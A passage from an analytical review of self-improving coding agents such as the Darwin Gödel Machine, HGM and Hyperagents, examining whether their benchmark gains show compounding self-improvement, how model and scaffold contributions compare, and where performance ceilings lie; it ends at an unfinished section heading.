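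The curve was flatter at first when the starting agent was mini-swe-agent, a small scaffold that people built and maintain, running on Claude Opus 5.5. The first accepted successor raised the score from 71.7% to 73.3%, a gain of one task. The third reached 80.0% and the sixth 83.3%. The models differ and each curve comes from a single run, but the contrast is what one would expect if the DGM's first step was steep because its starting agent was crude.

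### Against agents that people built

Whether a rise from 20% to 50% shows new ability depends on what other people's scaffolds could already do. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. The DGM reached 50.0% in the spring of 2025 and GEA reached 71.0% in early 2026, in each case some months after the leading systems.

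Leaderboard dates mix up models and scaffolds, so a comparison with the same model is more informative. Two of the comparisons below allow it.

| Evolved agent | First score | Last score | Human-built agent | Its score | Same model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM, 200 Verified tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | OpenHands | 51.0% | yes |
| HGM with GPT-5 mini, SWE-bench Lite | 44.0% | 49.0% | SWE-agent | 47.6% | yes |
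| HGM with GPT-5, SWE-bench Lite | – | 57.3% | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.7% | no |
| GEA, Verified | 20.0% | 71.0% | OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | no |
| GEA, Polyglot | 38.2% | 88.3% | Aider with GPT-5 | 52.0% | no |

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved two more tasks than the DGM's best agent when run with the same model on the same 200 tasks. The DGM's entire 30-point gain was therefore within what a human-built scaffold could already achieve, though the DGM made its gain without an engineer writing the edits. The gain was also large partly because Zhang and colleagues kept the first agent simple to make improvement easy to see. Robeyns and colleagues similarly concede that SICA's five-minute limit probably pushed its first score below what the model could do, and that much of the early gain came from editing files faster.

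The HGM went a little further than recovery. Its agent gained five points on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. SWE-agent, another open-source agent, had the best score there among those whose results the SWE-bench team had checked by September 2025. The first 3.6 points brought the HGM's agent level with SWE-agent, and the other 1.4, or about four tasks, put it ahead. However, 93 of the 300 tasks also belong to SWE-bench Verified, which the HGM had used in its search. On the remaining 207, its agent scored 40.1% and SWE-agent 39.6%, a difference of one task. Wang and colleagues also report that their 61.4% on the full Verified set beat every human-designed GPT-5 mini agent on the leaderboard.

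The Polyglot benchmark provides the best evidence that evolved agents can overtake human-designed ones. Aider is an open-source programming assistant whose developers had tested it on Polyglot for over a year. The DGM began below Aider and ended far above it on the same subset of tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues chose Aider as a representative agent, whereas on SWE-bench they compared the DGM with the best open-source system whose results had been checked. GEA's 36-point lead over Aider is harder to interpret because the two agents were tested with different models and perhaps on different numbers of tasks.

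By late 2026, the absolute scores of the early runs mattered much less. In Ren and colleagues' tests, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70.0% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification, about 20 points above where the DGM finished, though the samples differ. It is more useful to ask whether self-modification still improves a scaffold that people have already tuned. The measured gains there were smaller: 11.7 points on the Pro tasks (seven tasks out of 60, in one run), 8 on the Verified sample and 6 on Polyglot.

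### What the authors claim

These curves are often described in stronger terms than they support. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM as gathering stepping stones "along a path that unfolds into endless innovation". In their conclusion, they write that its "continuous increase in performance" brings "self-accelerating" systems a step closer. They also say there that the DGM still falls short of the best closed-source agents, that its model limits what it can do, and that whether a longer run would keep gaining is an open question. Eighty iterations that end level with OpenHands are equally consistent with endless innovation and with a search that was about to stop improving.

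Robeyns and colleagues more modestly hope that better coding will help later improvement steps, "hopefully compounding", but do not claim to have observed this. They also report that the agent struggled to think of new, workable changes and that a poor early idea often led to a series of variations on it, both of which work against compounding.

Wang and colleagues use "human-level" in their title to describe the design of coding agents, which they measure against SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite. They warn that both human and machine designs may overfit a leaderboard.

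Weng and colleagues come closest to claiming compounding outright. They write that GEA "gains enhanced self-improvement capabilities" as its archive grows more diverse, and point to its growing lead over the DGM. But that lead is a difference between two methods, and only a swap test could show that GEA's later agents were better improvers than its earlier ones.

The Hyperagents abstract describes systems that "continually improve their search for how to improve", but in the November revision Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", because the tasks, the models and the testing method all stayed fixed. On coding, their five runs ended at a median of 34.0% on the search tasks, with a 95% interval from 30.0% to 38.0%. The original DGM's 38.0% is at the upper edge of that interval, so making the improver editable brought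 no visible advantage on coding.

A rising DGM score is evidence of self-acceleration only if an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself, an assumption the DGM paper states openly.

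## Does a better coder make a better self-modifier?

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coder is a better self-modifier because an agent modifies itself by editing a code repository, which is the skill coding benchmarks test. The two tasks are especially similar in the DGM, where the parent agent receives the proposed modification as a GitHub issue, much like a SWE-bench task. If coding and self-modification are the same skill, each benchmark gain also improves the next modification. A system's coupling is the degree to which better coding scores go with better self-modification.

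To improve its agent, though, a self-improving system has to find a weakness, choose a change that would help, write that change without breaking anything, and judge whether the new version is better. SWE-bench mainly tests the third step. A programmer who can fix any bug that users report may still not know which feature the program needs next.

### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly with ablations, which are runs that remove or replace one part of a system. Besides the control in which the initial agent writes every modification, they ran a greedy version that always picks the best agent so far as the parent, as SICA does. They also ran a version without an archive, which always builds on the latest agent that can still edit code.

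| Version | Who writes the modifications | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot | Children that can edit code, SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full DGM | each parent | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver | the initial agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy choice of parent | each parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| No archive | each parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

With the improver fixed, the best score on SWE-bench still rose from 20.0% to 39.0%. That is 19 of the 30 points the full DGM gained, or 63%, without a better improver. On Polyglot, the fixed improver produced 14 of the 24 points, or 58%. This leaves 11 points on SWE-bench to attribute to the recursion, but that estimate compares only one run of each version, and the full DGM run cost about twice as much.

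The other two versions keep the recursion and change only which agent becomes a parent. Greedy selection lowered the DGM's score by 10.3 points, nearly as much as keeping the improver fixed did. Without an archive, the DGM gained only three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, even though every parent in that run modified itself. An archive with a fixed improver produced a much larger gain than recursion without an archive.

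The share of children that can still edit code is a more direct measure of the improver. In the full run, 41 of 80 children could, compared with 26 of 80 when the improver was held fixed. The run without an archive also produced only 26 working children, although its agents did modify themselves. This is likely because those agents never scored much above the initial agent, so they were probably no better at editing themselves either, which is consistent with the assumption that better coders make better self-modifiers.

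Having more working children also raises the chance that at least one scores well, but this alone explains little of the 11 points. If the children's scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 41 would beat the best of 26 by about two points on average. The rest would have to come from better edits, longer chains of edits, or luck.

A single early gain could also produce the whole gap. Once an agent has a tool that replaces one string instead of a whole file, its descendants inherit the tool, but the fixed improver never gets it. Researchers could test this by using the first agent with the tool as the fixed improver. If that run also reached about 50%, the recursion would have helped early on but hardly at all afterwards.

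### Where the DGM separates the two skills

The ablations compare agents only on how well they write modifications, because o1 decides what to change in both the full run and the control. An agent that scores 50% gets its ideas from the same model, with the same prompt, as an agent that scores 20%. Its better coding can affect the proposals only by giving o1 different code and different failures to examine. If choosing the right change is the harder part of self-modification, much of the skill comes from o1 rather than the agent. This also makes the control's 19-point gain less surprising, since the initial agent had a crude editor but received o1's ideas throughout.

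A change of model also weakens the link between Polyglot scores and skill at self-modification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) runs the scaffold when an agent modifies itself, but o3-mini runs it in the tests. The score measures how much the scaffold helps o3-mini, whereas the next modification depends on how much it helps Claude.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the best Polyglot agent with Claude. It solved 33.3% of the full benchmark, against 32.0% for the initial agent, a gain of three tasks out of 225. With o3-mini, the score had more than doubled. Yet the run with a fixed improver finished ten points behind the full DGM. The new tools may help Claude edit an agent's repository but not solve short exercises, or the ten-point gap may be due to luck. Either way, the rise in the o3-mini score is a poor measure of how much better the improver became.

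### After a large first step

ELITE avoids both breaks because its agent reads its own source code and proposes the changes itself, and the same model modifies the code and solves the tasks. If coding skill carries over to self-modification, it should do so here.

In the DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues traced, the first accepted update added 13 solved tasks out of 60, even though the agent that wrote it was by far the weakest coder in the sequence. The next four updates, written by much better coders, added three in total.

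The later agents may still have been better improvers, because an agent that solves 49 of 60 tasks is harder to improve than one that solves 36. But whether a generation produces a usable successor should depend less on how much room is left for improvement. The initial agent produced one in one of its two generations, and the later agents did so in four of eight. In generations 1, 3 and 7, the agent failed to put together a set of proposals. In generations 8 and 10, the automatic checks rejected the successor, once for breaking a rule on the order of tool calls and once for exceeding a limit on calls. Ten generations are too few to detect a moderate change, but reliability did not visibly improve when the coding score rose by more than 20 points.

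When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, three runs ended at an average of 59.4%, just below where they had started. An agent that usually writes working successors will sometimes write a broken one, and without the checks, that broken agent writes the next successor. Much of ELITE's progress therefore depends on a fixed set of checks.

In the run that started from mini-swe-agent, the gain per accepted update rose and then fell. The rise is consistent with the agent getting better at improving itself, but the gains were only a task or two each, so chance could easily explain it.

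### Scores and descendants

Wang and colleagues examined the assumption by looking at which agents have good descendants. They call an agent's capacity to produce good descendants metaproductivity. A high-scoring agent's descendants may never improve on it, while a lower-scoring agent's descendants may eventually perform far better. They call this the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

Their measure uses the clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If the search can identify its best agent at the end, the clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of agent a is

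CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) for a′ in C(a)]

Here C(a) is the clade of a when the search ends, U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves, and E is the average over all the ways the rest of the search could go. CMP therefore depends on the search rules and the remaining budget as well as on the agent.

Nobody knows this value during a run, so the HGM estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

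estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved in C(a) / tasks attempted in C(a)

Two invented agents show how this can reverse a ranking.

| Agent | Its own results | Its descendants' results | Own score | Estimated CMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 of 60 | 3 of 20 | 50% | 41% |
| B | 24 of 60 | 63 of 120 | 40% | 48% |

A looks like the better parent by its own score, but its descendants have failed at almost everything, so the HGM would lean towards B. Because an agent with few results may be better than its estimate, the HGM uses Thompson sampling rather than always picking the highest estimate. It draws a random success rate for each agent from a distribution that narrows as the agent's clade accumulates results, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. This gives little-tested branches a chance of being chosen. As the budget runs out, the HGM narrows the distributions further and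 concentrates on the clades that have done best.

Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing CMP exactly would be enough to make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that repeated tests are comparable, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget. The last assumption rules out one form of compounding, because a better improver cannot use less of the budget per modification.

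To check for the mismatch, Wang and colleagues compared two numbers for each agent in a method's finished search tree: the value the method uses to choose parents and the best score among the agent's descendants. For the DGM and SICA, the first value is based on the agent's own performance. For the HGM, it is the pooled estimate, from which they removed the branch with the best descendant so that its results could not help predict its own score. The weighted correlations weight each agent by the number of test results behind its prediction.

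| Correlation | DGM | SICA | HGM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.285 | 0.444 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.406 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.383 | 0.274 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.357 | 0.274 | 0.873 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. For SICA and the DGM, that share is between 8% and 20%. For the HGM's weighted correlation on SWE-bench it is 61%, but the HGM's unweighted correlation there is only slightly higher than SICA's. Each correlation also comes from that method's own tree, so the predictions were for different agents.

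Two effects distort these numbers as a measure of coupling. Inheritance raises them because a child starts with its parent's code, so good agents tend to have good children even if all agents are equally skilled at modifying themselves. But an agent's descendants also include all of its children's descendants, so a child's best descendant can never be better than its parent's, which lowers the numbers. Suppose a single line of agents scores 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The first three have the same best descendant, the one at 50%, so their own scores show no relationship to their best descendant's score, even though each of them produced an agent better than itself.

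Like the DGM's Polyglot run, the experiments used one model to write the modifications and another to solve the tasks. These were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench, and a large Qwen model and a smaller one on Polyglot. Some of the mismatch may come from this split. The correlations show that an agent's score is a poor guide to which agent a search should modify next, but they leave open whether better coders are better at modifying themselves.

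So far, the better guide has also made little difference to the final result. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the HGM's best agent solved two more tasks out of 60 than the DGM's. In Ren and colleagues' DeepSeek reruns, the HGM's average lead was one task. One of Ren and colleagues' ablations supports selection by score. In each generation, it tested seven children of the same parent on 30 tasks and continued from the one that solved the most. The run ended at 91.7% on the Pro tasks, above ELITE's average of 85.6% and above every DGM and HGM run with the same model. This was a single run that chose only between siblings, but choosing the best coder each time did not prevent it from reaching a high score.

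### Making the improver editable

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the DGM's assumption a limitation. In their example, an agent that learns to write better poems does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Their program therefore contains a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of earlier results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. In the main experiments, the meta agent cannot change the rule for choosing parents.

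Besides coding, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had the system predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and write reward functions, the scoring rules used in training, for a simulated four-legged robot. Both tasks were part of the same runs of 100 iterations. When the meta agent was fixed, so that its initial version wrote every modification, the median score on paper review stayed at 0.0, while the full system reached 0.710. On the robot task, the fixed meta agent raised the score from 0.060 to 0.213, and the full system raised it to 0.372. A fixed improver had produced most of the DGM's gain on coding, but here it produced none of the gain on paper review and about half of the gain on the robot task.

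The meta agents added some features that have little to do with solving tasks, including a tracker that compares scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. One memory entry says that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. Such a memory helps an agent make improvements over dozens of versions, but it would not directly raise the agent's score on a coding benchmark because it would not help fix a single GitHub issue.

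Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k, to measure how well a meta agent improves task agents. The meta agent receives a starting task agent and can produce up to k new ones, but it stays unchanged itself. Imp@k takes the new agent that scores best on validation tasks and subtracts the starting agent's score on separate test tasks from the new agent's score on them.

The researchers set k to 50 and used a new kind of task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. From each of five earlier runs on papers and robots, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most, counting gains less if they took many steps. They then tested each hyperagent's two parts together and separately.

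| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | initial | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Initial | from earlier run | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| From earlier run | initial | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| From earlier run | from earlier run | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This test swaps the meta agent and keeps the number of attempts equal, though not necessarily the cost. Starting from the initial task agent, the late meta agents gained 0.620 and the initial meta agent gained nothing. This is much more direct evidence than any benchmark curve that the late meta agents were better improvers, and their skill carried over to a kind of task they had not worked on.

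The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial task agent scores 0.0 because its answers are not in the required format, so the score doesn't measure how well the model can grade. Fixing the format may therefore produce most of the gain at once. The wide interval in the second row fits this explanation. Its limits come from medians of five resampled results, and a median of five is always one of the actual results, so at least one run with the initial meta agent probably gained about 0.560. The late meta agents may have been better mainly at noticing and fixing the format problem.

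A fairer test would start from a task agent that already works, such as ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that scores 0.670 on the test tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let a late meta agent modify both this grader and itself for 200 iterations. The grader's score rose to 0.700 on the test tasks and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. Giving the initial meta agent the same grader and budget would show how much of that gain depended on what the late one had learned.

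The test also does not show that improver skill grows along with task scores, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose the late hyperagents based on how much their descendants improved. Another of their experiments suggests that agents can score well on tasks without being useful improvers on a new one. They adapted the DGM's fixed instructions by hand to paper review and robotics, and its agents then reached 0.590 on paper review. As improvers on maths grading, agents from these runs had a median imp@50 of 0.0. The comparison with hyperagents is not exact, because the DGM's agents still depended on a fixed step for their instructions.

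In a further experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the full system on maths grading for 200 iterations, so that the meta agents could keep modifying themselves. Runs that began with the late hyperagents improved faster at first but ended at 0.640, against 0.610 for runs that began with the initial hyperagent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If better improvers had gone on to build still better ones, the runs with a head start should have pulled further ahead, but their early lead did not last. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that gains get harder at high scores, and ProofAutoGrader's score of 0.670 suggests that there was little room left for improvement.

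### Can engineers repair the link?

Weak coupling in these systems may be an engineering fault. Zhang and colleagues used o1 for the proposals because it reasoned better than the other available models, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself. They used o3-mini in the Polyglot tests to save time and avoid Claude's rate limits. A self-improving agent doesn't require either choice. Later systems have let one model do both jobs, made the improver editable, or chosen parents by their descendants' results.

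These repairs have had mixed results. The swap test on maths grading suggests that an editable improver can get better. But on paper review and robot tasks, hyperagents did not significantly outperform a DGM whose instructions a person had adapted to those tasks. In ELITE's traced run, one model proposed the changes, wrote them and solved the tasks, and most of the gain still came from the first update. On coding, where the two skills should overlap most, an editable improver has not yet shown an advantage.

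Selecting for improver skill also requires measuring it, which takes a lot of compute. A benchmark score requires testing one agent, whereas a single imp@50 value requires generating up to 50 new agents and testing each one. The HGM's pooled estimate takes far less compute because it reuses results the search has already collected. But it mixes an agent's skill at self-modification with the quality of the code its descendants inherit, so it can guide a search but doesn't show whether the improver is getting better.

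Even a complete repair would not change what the curves from earlier systems mean. If engineers have to build the link between coding skill and self-modification skill, a rising coding score is not evidence that they have built it.

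## Levelling off, the frozen model and the claim of open-ended progress

A coding score that stops rising is as hard to interpret as one that climbs. The system may have stopped finding improvements, the test may have no harder tasks left, or the model may have reached the limit of what any scaffold can get out of it. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a harder test or a newer model would make scores start rising again in some cases and not in others.

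### Three ceilings

The benchmark ceiling is the highest score the test allows, which is 100%, or a little less if some tasks reject correct patches. The model ceiling is the best score that any scaffold could get out of the frozen model. The search ceiling is the best score among the scaffolds that a particular search can reach, given its starting agent, its source of ideas, its rules and its budget. Each one limits the next:

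search ceiling ≤ model ceiling ≤ benchmark ceiling

A run therefore flattens at or below its search ceiling. If it stalls at 60%, the curve doesn't show whether a better search could take the same model to 62% or to 90%.

Finding out why a run levelled off requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. The DGM's control run did this by having the initial agent write every modification. It gained in early iterations, but Zhang and colleagues report that its gains "taper off quickly", and its best score was 39.0%. The full DGM reached 50.0% with the same model on the same benchmark. So unless luck explains the gap, the control run stopped at 39% because it had reached its search ceiling, not because of the model or the benchmark.

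This kind of comparison can only show that a model ceiling is higher than people thought. If every search stalls at 60%, that may be the model's ceiling, or all the searches may share a weakness. The ceiling is also hard to define, because a scaffold is a program, and a program could contain the answers to every task or a script that trains a better model. A useful definition has to exclude such cases.

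### The bounded-gain argument

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin ask what a frozen model implies about a system that keeps revising its own work. Their argument starts from a quality score V between 0 and 1. Suppose the starting draft has quality V(z₀) and round t raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ, where ηₜ is positive. Then for any number of rounds T,

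η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

If a score has a maximum, the total gains in an agent's best score so far cannot exceed the gap between its starting score and that maximum, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 20% has 80 points to gain, so its best score can rise by a full point no more than 80 times.

But the inequality does not determine when progress slows, and a bounded score can accelerate over most of its range. A system starting at 20% could gain 1 point, then 2, then 3, and so on up to 12, reaching 98% with every step larger than the one before. The cap would force it to slow down only after that.

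As their next premise, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent can reach, while the model's weights stay the same. If that set stayed fixed, so would the best result in it. In their example, an agent cannot tell good patches from bad ones because a test sometimes fails at random. It writes a small script that isolates the test and keeps the script, so in later rounds it can check patches that it could not check before.

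They also assume that the weights W set a final ceiling, V*(W), which is the best quality achievable with any scaffold the model can build. This may be lower than the model ceiling defined above, because people might write a scaffold that the model could not.

If both assumptions hold, a system with a frozen model must eventually level off, though not necessarily smoothly. Its performance might stay flat for a long time, then improve quickly again after it writes one useful tool. Getting past V*(W) would require changing the weights or the architecture, as loops that retrain the model do.

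Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the algebra. Lean cannot check the two assumptions, and nobody has measured whether they are true. *ImProver 2* (2026) gives the first assumption some support. It tested several models on rewriting formal proofs, with and without the same scaffold, and scored the best of 16 attempts. When the task was to shorten proofs, the scaffold raised a small DeepSeek model's average improvement from 0.118 to 0.236. The scaffold may have let the model produce rewrites it could not produce before, or the model may already have been able to produce them but needed more than 16 attempts.

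The team's work in Lean did refute one of its conjectures, that picking the best of several agents' answers could beat the best agent's ceiling. Under the corrected theorem, selection reaches that ceiling but cannot exceed it. The theorem defines a ceiling as the highest quality on any single problem, but a benchmark score is an average over many problems. If one agent solves half the tasks and another solves the other half, a perfect selector solves them all. Making several attempts and choosing one, as the DGM's best agents learned to do, can therefore raise a benchmark score well above that of any single attempt.

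In theory, a system avoids diminishing returns if its reachable set keeps growing fast enough, but its score on an ordinary benchmark still cannot exceed 100%. Flattening near the top is therefore weak evidence against compounding. A stall far below the top is stronger evidence, especially when another scaffold has scored higher with the same model, because the search then failed to find improvements that were possible.

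Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment to test their hypothesis but did not run it. It would give one unchanged model four scaffolds in turn: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools during a run and keep them. Each scaffold would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, continuing even after solving them. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If each new scaffold raised that share to a higher plateau, the reachable set would have grown without a change to the model. If the share stayed the same, these scaffolds would only be finding the same solutions sooner.

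### Gains that shrink for ordinary reasons

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues instead ran a simpler test of repeated revision. They gave mini-swe-agent four rounds on each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with two Claude models and three kinds of feedback between rounds, and repeated each combination five times. They scored every round by the share of a task's tests that passed. The table shows how much the average score for the best attempt so far rose from each round to the next.

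| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |

The gains shrink, as the theorem predicts, but they would probably have shrunk anyway, because tasks the agent had already solved count as zero gain and the remaining tasks were harder. In one set of 275 runs with Sonnet, 113 still had room to improve in the second round and only 49 in the fourth. The agent also revised only its answers while its scaffold stayed the same, so this was not a test of self-modification.

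The team then looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. Each commit (a saved set of changes) added or deleted about 77% as many lines as the one before. Commits also shrank in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools, where the figure was 86%. Programmers make their big changes first and polish afterwards, which can explain the decline without assuming that the AI system had a fixed set of reachable edits and was running out of useful ones.

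A more specific check found that sessions with Claude Opus and the less capable Claude Sonnet kept about the same share of the code they wrote. If stronger models can reach more good edits, the Opus sessions should have kept more. Since the two models differ clearly on benchmarks, and developers may have given Opus harder work, the result is better evidence of the measure's limits than of similar ability. The observed taper is real, but forecasters cannot use it to determine whether a ceiling is near, or which one.

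### A loop that only a strong model could run

STOP, the 2023 system whose improver rewrites itself, is the best-known demonstration that a self-improvement loop depends on its model. Its average result rose with GPT-4 and fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only three runs gained at least 3%.

GPT-3.5 failed despite a good start. With the original improver it scored 65%, compared with 61% for GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 suggested reasonable strategies, such as genetic algorithms, but implemented them too crudely or incorrectly. One typical edit replaced random strings in a program, with a small probability per line. This did little harm to the short programs in the test problems but broke the improver, which is longer. In other runs, most changes made things worse, and the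 loop settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which made further improvement impossible. Mixtral declined more slowly because its edits were mostly harmless, such as better documentation.

GPT-4, by contrast, wrote working versions of well-known search methods. One improver kept the three best solutions and tried bolder changes early and more conservative ones as its budget ran down. Even so, Zelikman and colleagues considered STOP fundamentally limited because the model itself does not improve, and they did not think its scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

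All three models are long outdated, so the result is weak evidence about which models can run such a loop now. But the pattern has reappeared. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more rigid methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. In the 2026 reruns of the DGM, the gain was ten points larger with DeepSeek-V4-Flash than with Qwen-3.7-Plus, which started from a much lower score. A stronger model may raise the search ceiling as well as the model ceiling, because the same model proposes and writes the edits.

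### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

The evaluation company Vals AI compared models on SWE-bench Verified, using mini-swe-agent for almost all of its 88 entries. This scaffold gives the model only a command line. The resulting scores can be compared with the gains from scaffold search and with a few tests of commercial scaffolds.

| What changed | What stayed the same | First score | Last score | Difference |
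| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-swe-agent | 69.0% | 96.2% | +27.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 | mini-swe-agent | 76.4% | 97.0% | +20.6 |
| GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 | mini-swe-agent | 60.8% | 69.0% | +8.2 |
| Scaffold, through the HGM's search | GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | +8.2 |
| Scaffold, through the DGM's search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | +30.0 |
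| mini-swe-agent to Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% | −2.8 |
| mini-swe-agent to Codex | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% | −6.2 |

The DGM's gain is the largest in the table, but its first agent was deliberately crude. After 8,000 task attempts, the HGM's best scaffold solved 61.4% of the tasks with GPT-5 mini. The same model solves 60.8% in mini-swe-agent, a difference of three tasks out of 500. GEA ended at 71.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Vals AI measured that model at 70.0% in the minimal scaffold, with extended reasoning switched on. The HGM and GEA searches therefore produced scaffolds that scored about the same as a small hand-written one.

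Professional engineers built more elaborate scaffolds for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Both scored below mini-swe-agent with the same model, though they cost less than half as much per task.

Differences of a few points in this table may come from the evaluation settings. The SWE-bench team warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-swe-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the two versions pass on the model's commands in different ways. Epoch AI reports that its SWE-bench Verified scores improved significantly in February 2026, after an upgrade of its scaffold, test environments and token limits. In the ELITE experiments, mini-swe-agent with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 70.0% of a sample from the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with 97.0% for Opus 5 unless the sample was harder or the limits were tighter. Some of the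 rise across models may also reflect training on SWE-bench, which Zhang and colleagues consider likely to be in the training data.

The effects of model and scaffold are also not simply additive. The DGM's first agent scored no higher with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, than with the original one, so a bad enough scaffold can cancel the benefit of a better model. A model that reasons longer also needs less help from its scaffold. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports two scaffold searches with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks. One, HGM-H, combines the editable improver of Hyperagents with the HGM's search. The other, the Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM), adds a code reviewer that evolves along with the coder. In both searches, the coders ran at low reasoning effort, where the model spends little time thinking before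 it acts, while the meta agent that modified them ran at high effort. The team then tested the best scaffolds at higher reasoning effort on tasks the searches had not used.

| Reasoning effort | mini-swe-agent | Best HGM-H scaffold | Best RQGM scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the RQGM's scaffold scores 13.3 points higher than the minimal one. At high effort its lead shrinks to 2.7 points, and the HGM-H scaffold falls slightly behind. Raising the effort from low to high in mini-swe-agent adds 14.2 points, more than either search achieved. Much of what the two searches found seems to replace thinking the model could have done itself, though a search with high-effort coders might have found different and better scaffolds. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, reports a similar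 result from another group. With equal feedback and computing budgets, automatic scaffold evolution did not consistently beat spending more computation on each problem.

These comparisons suggest that a search makes large gains, as ELITE's first step did, when the starting scaffold leaves much of the model's ability unused, and small gains otherwise. They also suggest that the model ceiling is fairly close to the scores of good simple scaffolds, though nobody has ruled out a better scaffold.

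### What an archive can keep open

The claim that the DGM can lead to "endless innovation" needs a definition of open-endedness. Zhang and colleagues cite Hughes and others (2024), who call a system open-ended if it can keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. The DGM paper also uses "open-ended exploration" to mean keeping an archive of agents and branching from any of them. The paper's ablation shows that this method helps, but a search that benefits from an archive can still stop producing anything new.

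Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to expect further progress. Python can express any computable process, so in principle an agent could turn itself into any program. Every agent in the archive without a perfect score also keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so with enough computing power the search could follow any path to improvement. Both reasons concern what is possible in unlimited time. An actual run had 80 draws, and in practice the search can follow a path only if the frozen model is reasonably likely to write each edit along it.

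A fixed benchmark also limits how much novelty an observer can see. An agent that starts with 40 of 200 tasks solved can set at most 160 new records, and only if it gains one task at a time. The DGM's best agent solved half of the tasks, so the run ended far from this limit. But the run might have produced new abilities that solved none of the remaining tasks. These could have gone unnoticed because they would not have raised the score, and the selection rule would not have favored agents that had them.

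Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that letting the tasks evolve together with the agents would free the system from a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes", which implies that their own experiments fall short of that standard. They also expect better models and self-written training scripts to raise the limit on performance. Their claim is best read as being about the design. Nothing in the loop requires this particular model or benchmark, so progress could resume whenever someone replaces them. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats 50% as a permanent limit, but it also means that continued progress would depend partly on whoever supplies the new model and benchmark.

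### Letting the evaluator change

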